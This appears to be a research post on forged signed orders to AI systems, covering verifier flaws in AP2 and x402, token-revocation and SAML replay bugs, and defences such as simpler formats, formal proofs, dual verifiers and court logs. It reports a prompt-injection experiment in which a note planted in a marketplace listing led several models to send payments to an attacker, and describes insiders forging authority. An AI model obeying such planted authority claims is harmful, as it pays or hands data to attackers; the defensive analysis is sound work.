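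New code also adds errors. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, examined AP2's sample programs. If the file of trusted root certificates was missing, the Python version started with an empty list of trust anchors. It should then have rejected every certificate, but the empty list made it skip chain validation, so it accepted a mandate signed with a certificate that anybody could have made.

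The Go version did not have this error. Google's bug-reward programme declined Louck's AP2 reports, and the flaw is in sample code, not in a payment service with known customers. Still, companies that build on sample code can copy its mistakes.

A more serious flaw affected x402 itself. KAI, an automated system for finding security flaws, discovered that x402's Python and Go code accepted forged payment authorisations from undeployed smart wallets. A smart wallet is a program that determines which signatures count as its owner's, and it is stored on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. If the wallet is undeployed, meaning its owner has not yet put it on the blockchain, the payer must send instructions for creating it along with the payment. The verifier must then rely partly on material from the person it is checking, much as it does when a token carries its own key. Coinbase, the company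 behind x402, confirmed the flaw through its reward programme.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99 per cent of x402 transactions, against eight security rules. All 15 broke at least one. This gives the second premise only limited support, because most of the 49 violations concerned timing, fees or payments that were bound to fail. Only one facilitator broke the rule that the payer's authorisation must be authentic.

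Research on agent payments often leaves such flaws out. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogue 48 threats to AP2 but assume that programs implement its cryptography correctly and that attackers cannot forge signatures. This lets them concentrate on other dangers, but it means their catalogue is no evidence of how often these assumptions fail.

### What "valid" leaves out

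An AI system can also go wrong when the verifier works correctly. Villa and colleagues looked for applications that relied on a check their library did not perform. They started with cases where libraries disagreed but each behaved defensibly, then used a map of software dependencies to find programs that might be affected.

One was an open-source program that lets language models answer questions from a collection of documents. It kept a list of revoked tokens so that a token would stop working when its user logged out. The list stored each token as an exact string of characters, but the same signature can be spelled in several ways. Each character of a token encodes six bits, so the 86 characters needed to write a 64-byte (512-bit) ECDSA signature can hold 516 bits. The four spare bits are in the last character and allow 16 possible spellings.

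The developers designed the token library to ignore the spare bits, for compatibility with older tokens. When the researchers revoked a token, the program rejected its usual spelling but accepted another spelling of the same token. An attacker needed a valid token first, but could keep using it after it was revoked, until it expired.

The other case was a widely used identity service that accepted signed SAML responses. The signature proves that a response is genuine but not that it is new. Some SAML libraries record which responses they have already accepted, while others leave this to the application. The identity service kept a record for one login method but not for another, so the researchers could reuse the same response repeatedly. An attacker would first have to capture a victim's response.

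In both cases the key holder had signed the message. Villa and colleagues conclude that applications "misread successful verification as trusted verification". The second premise is therefore too narrow, because an application can grant more than the signer intended even if the verifier never accepts a forgery.

It is unclear how often this happens. The researchers shortlisted 300 projects that might have inherited one of the two behaviours. A first automated audit produced a demonstration of a flaw in 159 of them, but the researchers are still checking these results.

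Payment systems have had similar flaws. Louck found that AP2's Python sample for issuing payment credentials checked that a mandate was valid but not who had presented it, so any agent with a copy of the mandate could obtain a credential. The Go version also checks the caller. Wang and colleagues found a facilitator that did not reserve a payment while checking it, so a buyer could attach one payment to many simultaneous requests and receive several items for the price of one.

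A signature may also cover less than people assume. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines agents that pay in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. The user's mandate may describe a whole purchase, but the token enforces only the fields the wallet signed. In x402's usual format, these are the payer, the payee, the amount, a period of validity and a number that prevents reuse, but not what the user agreed to buy.

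A court order with a genuine signature could go wrong in the same ways. The internet provider's AI system might carry out an order that the court had withdrawn, or carry out the same order twice. Villa and colleagues also found a token library that could accept a token meant for one recipient as if it were meant for another. Similarly, the AI system might carry out an order addressed to a different company.

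### How much authority one flaw gives

The third premise is true of the worst flaws only. The table compares four that differ in what a forger needs and gains.

| Flaw | What the forger needs | What the forger gains |
|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL trusted an invented certificate authority | nothing from the court | any order, in any institution's name |
| XML signature wrapping | one genuine signed order | any order, in that court's name |
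| SAML response accepted twice | a victim's signed response | another login as that victim |
| Revoked token accepted in another spelling | a valid token | continued use until the token expires |

A forger may not need a flaw in the verification software. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) notes that AP2 does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy, and Aviv and colleagues make the same point. An attacker can mislead the shopping agent before anyone signs, and the user's genuine signature will then authorise the wrong purchase. In the court example, a forger could bribe a clerk or trick a judge into signing. A stolen key would also work, and a better verifier would not stop it, because the signature would be correct.

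These routes may well be easier than finding a flaw, but they have different limits. A stolen key lets the thief sign as one institution until that institution revokes the key. A bribed clerk knows who paid the bribe. The wolfSSL flaw would have let a forger imitate every court whose orders went through the affected function, without contacting any of them.

Maintainers patch most of the flaws that researchers report, often within days, but a patch does not undo orders that an AI system has already carried out. The system's owner may also be unable to install the patch. GitLab's *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (2026) describes a flaw that put merchants at risk if their facilitator ran an outdated version of x402's software. Merchants who had updated all their own software would still have had to wait for the facilitator to update.

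### How much "valid" should change the odds

The argument so far shows that "valid" is not proof, but it can still be strong evidence. Suppose the verifier accepts every genuine order, and a forged order passes only if the forger has a working flaw, which happens with probability q. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after "valid" = odds before × 1/q,

where the odds are the chance that the order is genuine divided by the chance that it is forged. If the two are equally likely to begin with, q = 1% gives odds of 100 to 1, so the order is genuine with a probability of about 99 per cent. With q = 50% the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

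The starting odds matter just as much. Suppose that genuine requests to preserve one customer's messages outnumber forged ones by 1,000 to 1, and that for an order to hand over every customer's password the ratio is reversed:

| Order | Odds before checking | Probability genuine if q = 1% | Probability genuine if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve one customer's messages | 1,000 to 1 | 99.999% | 99.95% |
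| No information either way | 1 to 1 | 99% | 67% |
| Hand over every password | 1 to 1,000 | 9% | 0.2% |

Even with the better verifier, the order to hand over the passwords is probably a forgery. For the order to be more likely genuine than forged, the AI system would need evidence that multiplies the odds by more than 1,000, but this signature multiplies them by only 100. A second signature would add nothing if the same flaw let the forger fake both. Phoning the court could provide the remaining evidence if the forger could not answer the call.

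These values of q are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real one. Even a measured q would not be enough to show how likely an accepted order is to be forged, because for any given q that likelihood rises with the number of forgery attempts. Suppose that 1,000 genuine orders arrive along with one forgery from each of 100 forgers, only one of whom has a working flaw. Then q is 1% and the starting odds are 10 to 1. If the other 99 forgers realise that they will fail and give up, q rises to 100% and the starting odds rise to 1,000 to 1, but the verifier still passes 1,000 genuine orders and one forgery.

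The same formula shows when stolen keys matter more than flaws. If 5 per cent of forgers have a stolen key and 1 per cent, independently, have a flaw they can use, a forged order has a 5.95 per cent chance of passing verification. If an order is equally likely to be genuine or forged before the check, one that passes has a 94.4 per cent chance of being genuine. Removing the flaw raises this only to 95.2 per cent. An institution that guards its keys badly should fix that before worrying about its correspondents' software.

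An AI system might notice on its own that an order is implausible, and in effect apply lower starting odds, as the formula requires. But a forger can make an order look ordinary, for example by asking for one customer's messages at a time. And the orders that matter most for preventing a coup would look strange even if they were genuine. If a court ordered every government AI system to stop obeying the president, none of those systems would have seen anything like it before. A system that dismissed the order as a probable forgery would be helping the president. But a forger could shut down any system that obeyed every order with a valid signature. Checking the signature doesn't resolve this dilemma, because a valid signature multiplies the odds by the same amount for every order.

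### What is different about AI

People who rely on signature verifiers face many of the same problems. CurveBall, for example, threatened anyone who used an affected version of Windows. But AI systems differ from human clerks in a few ways that make a flaw more useful to a forger.

Many copies of an AI system can share one verifier. As an indication of scale, more than 60,000 sellers used the 15 x402 facilitators that Wang and colleagues tested, and Coinbase alone handled about half of the transactions. The copies may also share their judgement. If a forged order gets past the verifier, they are more likely to react alike than clerks at separate companies, one of whom might ring the court.

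AI systems can also act on a forged order before anyone notices. An x402 payment is effectively irreversible once it is on the blockchain, and no equivalent of a credit card company can return the money. An AI system that copied a customer's messages to a forger could not take them back either.

The third difference is that a language model reads both instructions and evidence as text. If the verifier's answer reaches the model as the words "signature verified", a forger can write the same words in the order itself. The model may not be able to tell which words came from the verifier, in which case the forger needs no flaw in the verifier. AP2 requires every role, even one that uses a language model, to do all validation in deterministic code. *Mandato*, a design from August 2026, goes further with a separate program that compares each action an agent attempts with a signed mandate and blocks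 the action if the mandate does not allow it. Text that fools the model would not get past this program, though the program still needs a sound verifier of its own.

Louck's experiments suggest that false claims of authority can work on some models. The researcher planted a note in a marketplace's description of a payment service. In one version, the note claimed that marketplace policy required agents to send payments to a certain address, which belonged to the attacker. Eight models each received 180 trials:

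| Model | Trials in which it used the attacker's address |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

An appeal to compliance, a technical instruction and a claim of authority worked about equally well. Model size did not explain the differences, since Claude 3 Haiku is small and never complied. Louck attributes the resistance to alignment training. The percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would treat a forged court order. None of the notes claimed that somebody had verified a signature, and all eight models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. But five of the eight behaved identically in every trial, which supports the worry about copies that share the same judgement.

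Developers also give their models written guidance. *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave and is central to their training, but the company warns that they may not always live up to it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists how to handle claims of authority among the questions to settle. Even from perfect guidance, a model could learn at most which source to believe, not whether a particular signature was real.

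### Who could use a hidden flaw

An ordinary criminal who found a flaw that let them forge court orders might use it to steal messages or money. Others could gain more by keeping the flaw secret until they needed it.

Intelligence agencies look for such flaws as part of their work, and the NSA could have kept CurveBall secret instead of reporting it. The more AI systems obey signed orders, the more valuable a forgery method is to an agency, and the harder it may be to persuade the agency to disclose it.

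A library's maintainers usually learn of a flaw before the public does. wolfSSL's maintainers knew about the empty-hash flaw for almost two weeks before they released a patch, and a dishonest maintainer could have used that time to forge certificates. A maintainer could also add a flaw on purpose. The duplicated line in Apple's software was probably an accident, but a deliberate one could have looked the same.

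The leaders of AI companies are a particular concern because the rule should restrain them too. Davidson and colleagues warn that a few insiders could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at hacking. The insiders could have it search the validation library for a flaw and, if it found one, forge the court's permission for whatever they wanted to do. Anthropic's reports to open-source projects show that one company can know of thousands of flaws with no known fix, though few are likely to be signature flaws.

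Insiders may not need a flaw, because whoever runs an AI system usually chooses its verifier and trust anchors. They could install their own root certificate or replace the verifier with a program that always returns "valid". Checking signatures therefore restrains the operator only if someone else controls the verifier and trust anchors.

The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend would also have to cover the signature verification library. They want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties, but an audit of the model alone would miss a flaw in the library. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would give little protection against forged orders if the providers all used the same library.

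Anyone who keeps a flaw secret risks someone else finding it. Coinbase closed KAI's report as a duplicate because someone else had already reported the flaw. GitHub and PortSwigger found the weaknesses in ruby-saml independently. An agency that kept a forgery method for use against foreign governments could therefore leave its own government's AI systems open to the same forgery, without knowing who else had discovered the method.

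## What would make such checks safer?

Many of the flaws described so far were in code that a verifier needs only because its format allows choices. Removing those choices would prevent more flaws than any other change to the verifier, but signers would also have to adopt the restricted format.

### Formats with fewer choices

Suppose the courts and the internet provider agree that every order will be a plain text file with a separate Ed25519 signature. The provider collects each court's public key in advance, through a channel it trusts. When an order arrives, the verifier uses the stored key to check the signature over every byte of the file and gives the AI system those same bytes.

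| What the format leaves out | Earlier flaws this would have prevented |
|---|---|
| A field naming the algorithm | tokens with the algorithm "none"; wolfSSL's empty hash |
| Keys or curve parameters sent with the message | CurveBall; keys in token headers; the identity point in Sigstore |
| Certificate chains | the bakery's certificates; Botan's false root; wolfSSL's invented authorities |
| Canonicalization | comments in XML; void canonicalization; Mastodon's rearranged messages |
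| Signatures over part of a file | XML signature wrapping; forged updates to signed PDFs |
| Pictures, fonts and annotations | text hidden under a picture |

Programmers could still make errors in the arithmetic, like the one that let Java accept two zeros as a signature, or slips like the duplicated line that made Apple's software skip the signature check. Somebody could also resend a genuine order, unless the order contains a number, an addressee and an expiry date, and the AI system checks them.

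A shorter program also has fewer places for errors. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein, 2026) cites Blessing, Specter and Weitzner's analysis of 312 vulnerability announcements, which found 0.45 published vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines added to NSS and 1.19 per 1,000 lines added to OpenSSL. At those rates, leaving out 10,000 lines would avoid roughly 5 to 12 vulnerabilities, though only some would involve signatures.

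Without certificates, a provider dealing with 500 courts would have to collect 500 keys and replace each stolen one by hand. A compromise is to keep certificates but accept only one root, one algorithm and one fixed chain. Windows Update had a similar arrangement and was not vulnerable to CurveBall.

Browsers can't be so strict, because they have to handle certificates that already exist. Firefox deliberately breaks a rule of the certificate standard to stay compatible with some of them. Courts and internet providers are a smaller group and could agree on one format, but they would still need the old software for the signed PDFs already in their files.

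### Proving the code correct

If the format has to stay complicated, programmers can try to prove that the code handles it correctly. In formal verification, they write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. A computer then checks a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input.

Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict*, did this for chain validation. Their program, Verdict, must accept a leaf certificate exactly when there is a chain that meets these conditions:

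- It starts at the leaf and ends at a certificate in the store of trusted roots.
- Every certificate in between is one that the verifier received.
- Each certificate's signature is correct under the key of the certificate above it.
- No certificate appears twice.
- The chain satisfies a policy that the user has chosen.

The first condition rules out CurveBall, Botan's false root and wolfSSL's endless chain of invented authorities, and the third rules out wolfSSL's acceptance of random bytes as a signature. A programmer who had made any of these mistakes could not have completed the proof.

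The bakery's certificates are different because the rule that only an authority may issue certificates belongs to the policy, and Verdict relies on the policy being right. If somebody left that rule out of the policy, the program would accept the bakery's certificates and the proof would still be correct.

Lin and colleagues therefore added a way to prove that a policy follows particular requirements in the standards. They modelled the policies of Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL and checked each against 20 requirements. Chrome's policy met 8, Firefox's met 10 and OpenSSL's met 11. Most of the departures they discuss are not security-critical. For example, Chrome doesn't check whether a trusted root certificate has expired.

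Sometimes the standard contradicts itself. Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues, who built an earlier verified validator, point out in *ARMOR* that the internet's certificate rules require serial numbers to be positive in one sentence and non-negative in another. The rules therefore both forbid and allow zero, and whoever writes the specification has to choose which rule to follow.

Speed used to be a serious obstacle. Lin and colleagues timed several validators on certificate chains from public logs. The table gives the average time per chain in microseconds (millionths of a second):

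| Policy | Original program | Verdict | Verdict with faster, unverified signature routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 84 | 174 | 86 |
| Firefox | 167 | 157 | 69 |
| OpenSSL | 97 | 167 | 78 |

ARMOR took about 66,000 microseconds, or a fifteenth of a second. That is too slow for a busy web server, but a provider checking court orders could use even ARMOR.

A bigger problem for the provider is that these tools leave out some checks. ARMOR doesn't check for revoked certificates. Verdict can compare certificates with a list of revoked ones, but it doesn't support online status checks. If a court's key were stolen, the court would depend on the provider to keep that list up to date.

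A proof also doesn't guarantee that a validator will accept the certificates people actually use. In its own tests, ARMOR gave the same result as most of the 11 libraries at least 99.48 per cent of the time. But Lin and colleagues found that it rejected every root certificate in a collection of tricky test cases. Verdict did better, matching Chrome and Firefox on all 10.6 million logged chains. It differed from OpenSSL on seven, because of an error in OpenSSL.

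About 670 lines of Verdict's own code are unproven but must be correct. They connect the validator to the libraries that do the signature arithmetic. wolfSSL's empty-hash flaw was in a similar place, where the certificate code passed its work to the signature code. Verdict's documentation calls it "still a very experimental tool".

### Errors around the proofs

Verdict takes some of its signature routines from libcrux, a library with formally verified parts. libcrux also supports ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature scheme. An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and in the smallest version of the scheme the verifier must reject the signature if any of them reaches 130,994 in size. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) reports that libcrux used a limit of 262,066 instead, because a constant in the code was twice its correct value. The format can't hold a number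 above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything.

The developers had marked the low-level arithmetic for verification but not the code that decides whether a signature is valid. RustSec's *Incorrect Check of Signer Response Norm During Verification* (2026) confirms that libcrux accepted signatures a correct verifier would reject, and lists version 0.0.8 as fixed. Version 0.0.9 fixed another false acceptance, which RustSec says also required an attacker to generate the public key maliciously. Bernstein does not count the first flaw as severe, because nobody has shown that it lets an attacker sign a new message.

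Specifications can be wrong too. One in libcrux was supposed to multiply x by y but multiplied x by itself, so that 3 times 5 would be 9. The program multiplied correctly, but one that didn't could have passed a proof based on this specification. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes a proof for another algorithm that included the false claim that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The error remained because the developers' default settings skipped slow proofs, so the computer had never checked this one.

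Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, had written for libcrux's developers that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as verified code. None of the thirteen seems to be a program error missed by a completed proof against a correct specification.

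Bhargavan's experience with an older library, HACL*, is similar. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found errors in the small unverified parts. A user who reads "formally verified" on a library's website should therefore ask which parts have proofs and whether the developers run them.

Even after someone has run a proof, the program still needs ordinary tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption program whose specification was right for the smallest keys but wrong for larger ones. The proof succeeded, and only tests with the larger keys exposed the error. Proofs can also expose errors in programs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that verifying part of Microsoft's SymCrypt library revealed a routine that could return a few wrong bytes. Microsoft's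 team found the same error independently by differential testing.

Proofs used to take experts a long time to write, but AI is making this faster. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents an AI agent that wrote a new proof for curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses, without changing its code. People still have to check that the specification matches the standard.

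A complete proof that the signature-checking code was correct would have ruled out the Java bug that accepted a signature made of two zeros, and the RSA bugs that accepted signatures containing garbage data. It would not stop signature wrapping, which works even against a correct verifier because the application acts on a different part of the message from the part that was verified.

### Two verifiers that must agree

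The provider could run two unrelated verifiers and obey an order only if both return "valid". A forger who knew of a flaw in one would need a file that the other also accepted. This would have blocked attacks that used many of the flaws Chai found, since Chai detects a flaw only when libraries disagree.

The cost is more false rejections. Suppose that each verifier wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine orders and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of forged ones, and that their errors are independent. An order passes both verifiers with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01 per cent if it is genuine, so requiring both rejects about 2 per cent. Other rules give other balances:

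| Rule for accepting an order | Genuine orders rejected | Forged orders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

The provider can reject fewer genuine orders by phoning the court when an order passes one verifier and fails the other. Of 10,000 genuine orders, 198 would get this split result, and only one would fail both.

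These figures depend on failures being independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of one program written independently from the same requirements. According to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, each version went through a million automated tests. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption did not hold for their program.

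Different programmers can make the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such failures to shared readings of ambiguous requirements, similar designs and similar reasoning. Certificate rules have this kind of ambiguity. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, but versions from one AI model might well share even more mistakes than versions by different people.

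A second verifier can still help if its errors partly overlap with the first's. Suppose it accepts 20 per cent of the forgeries that the first accepts. The pair then accepts 0.2 per cent of all forgeries, which is twenty times the figure in the table but a fifth of what one verifier accepts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that found useful gains without independence. But a forger can look for flaws that both verifiers share, so the proportion that both accept could rise over time.

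The verifiers also have to work separately. If one parser extracts the signature and the certificates for both, an error in the parser affects both. And if each verifier does only part of the verification, adding a second can make the system less secure, as the two parsers in ruby-saml did. Each should read the original file, do every check and return the text it checked. The provider should then compare the two texts. With signature wrapping, both verifiers would correctly return "valid", so the provider would be safe only if the AI system read the returned text.

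A court can also sign every order twice with different algorithms, so that a forger has to defeat both. Bernstein recommends combining Ed25519 with ML-DSA, and estimates that attackers will be able to break far fewer of these key pairs than ML-DSA keys used alone, even years after the first quantum attack. The second signature mainly protects against broken mathematics and faulty signing software. It doesn't help if the verifier misidentifies the text that both signatures cover.

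### Asking the court

A phone call to the court would expose a forged order whatever flaw the forger had used. It would also catch most uses of a stolen key. The provider must already have the number, because a forger can print any number on the order. The call fails if the forger can answer it, or if the clerk who answers has taken a bribe. Confirmation by signed email is much weaker, since the same library would check the signature.

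Phone calls are too slow for thousands of orders a day. A court could instead publish the hash of every order it issues in a public log, and the AI system could look up each order there before acting. A forged order would be missing from the log.

A log has several weak points:

- The AI system must look up the text it is about to obey. In a wrapped message, the genuine order would be in the log and the forged one would not.
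- The system has to know that it is reading the court's log. If it relies on the flawed library to check the log's website certificate, a forger can supply a fake log.
- Secret orders need extra care. Somebody who suspects that a court is watching a certain person could hash the standard wording with that person's name and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each order prevents this.
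- A bribed clerk may be able to add a false entry.

The provider can also wait before doing anything that can't be undone. For example, it might notify the court of each order it receives and hand over messages only after 24 hours. This helps only if somebody at the court reads the notices, so a forger would send the order on a holiday weekend. The delay can also do harm, for instance if the police need a kidnapped person's location.

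Finally, a person can review the most consequential orders. Reviewers may notice an implausible request, but they may be looking at the same forged page and the same "valid" result as the AI system. They may also stop reading closely after approving a thousand genuine orders. If only orders covering 100 or more customers are reviewed, a forger can avoid review by sending several orders that cover 99 each. The provider should therefore count the total number of customers across orders, including orders in the names of different courts.

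### Installing the repair

A patch for the library may reach the provider only through a new release from the company that built the AI system. If nobody knows which library the system contains, the patch may never arrive.

Installing patches quickly removes only part of the danger. Bernstein cites Blessing and colleagues' finding that 201 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS were exploitable for 5.13 years on average. A month's delay in installing a patch would add less than 2 per cent to that, but that month would be unusually dangerous because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw is. Until the provider has installed the patch, it could have the AI system treat every "valid" result from that library as unconfirmed and phone the court to confirm the order.

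Updates can also introduce flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-24850 Detail* (2026) describes an ML-DSA library that began accepting some invalid signatures in version 0.0.4. The standard requires certain positions in a signature to be in strictly increasing order, but the new version allowed repeats because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". A provider that installed every update immediately would have replaced a correct check with a faulty one. Saved test cases can catch such an error if at least one of them triggers it.

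The provider also needs to confirm that an update is genuine, usually by checking a signature. If the flawed library performs that check, a forger can send a false update that makes the flaw permanent. Attackers have targeted update signatures before. According to Bernstein, the Flame malware relied on a difficult attack that broke one of Microsoft's update keys. The updater should therefore use a separate verifier with a fixed key. Package managers often don't help, because most of those Ryan tested don't check signatures by default.

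### Orders to stop and orders to act

All these measures leave some errors, and most of them reduce false acceptance at the price of more false rejection or delay. How far to go depends on what the order demands. Obeying is the less harmful choice on average if

odds that the order is genuine > harm of obeying a forgery / harm of ignoring a genuine order.

Suppose one court order tells the provider's AI system to stop closing customers' accounts, and another tells it to hand over a customer's messages. The numbers here are invented:

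| | Harm of obeying a forgery | Harm of ignoring a genuine order | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop closing accounts for a day | 1 | 20 | 1 to 20 |
| Hand over messages today | 50 | 1 | 50 to 1 |

Suppose forged orders outnumber genuine ones by 100 to 1, and the verifier accepts every genuine order and 1 per cent of forgeries. An order it accepts is then as likely to be forged as genuine. Those odds are good enough for the AI system to stop closing accounts, but far too low for it to hand over the messages. If a forger could fake only one confirming phone call in a hundred, a successful call would raise the odds that the order is genuine to 100 to 1, and the system could then hand over the messages.

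A sensible default is therefore to obey stop orders at once and confirm them afterwards, but to confirm orders to act before obeying them. This default has exceptions, because stopping a hospital's systems or a power grid can kill people. An order's wording is also a poor guide to which kind it is, since "stop blocking this account" is an order to open the account. The provider should classify orders by their effects and whether those effects could be reversed.

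If AI systems obey stop orders on weak evidence, more people will forge them, and the odds that an order is genuine before it is checked will fall. The provider could limit the damage from one forger by making an unconfirmed stop order lapse after a day and ignoring repeats.

But somebody then has to decide what happens if the court can't be reached. If the AI system resumes work when it hears nothing, a government that wants to ignore the court can cut the court's phone lines. If the system stays stopped until the court answers, a forger can keep it stopped by cutting the lines.
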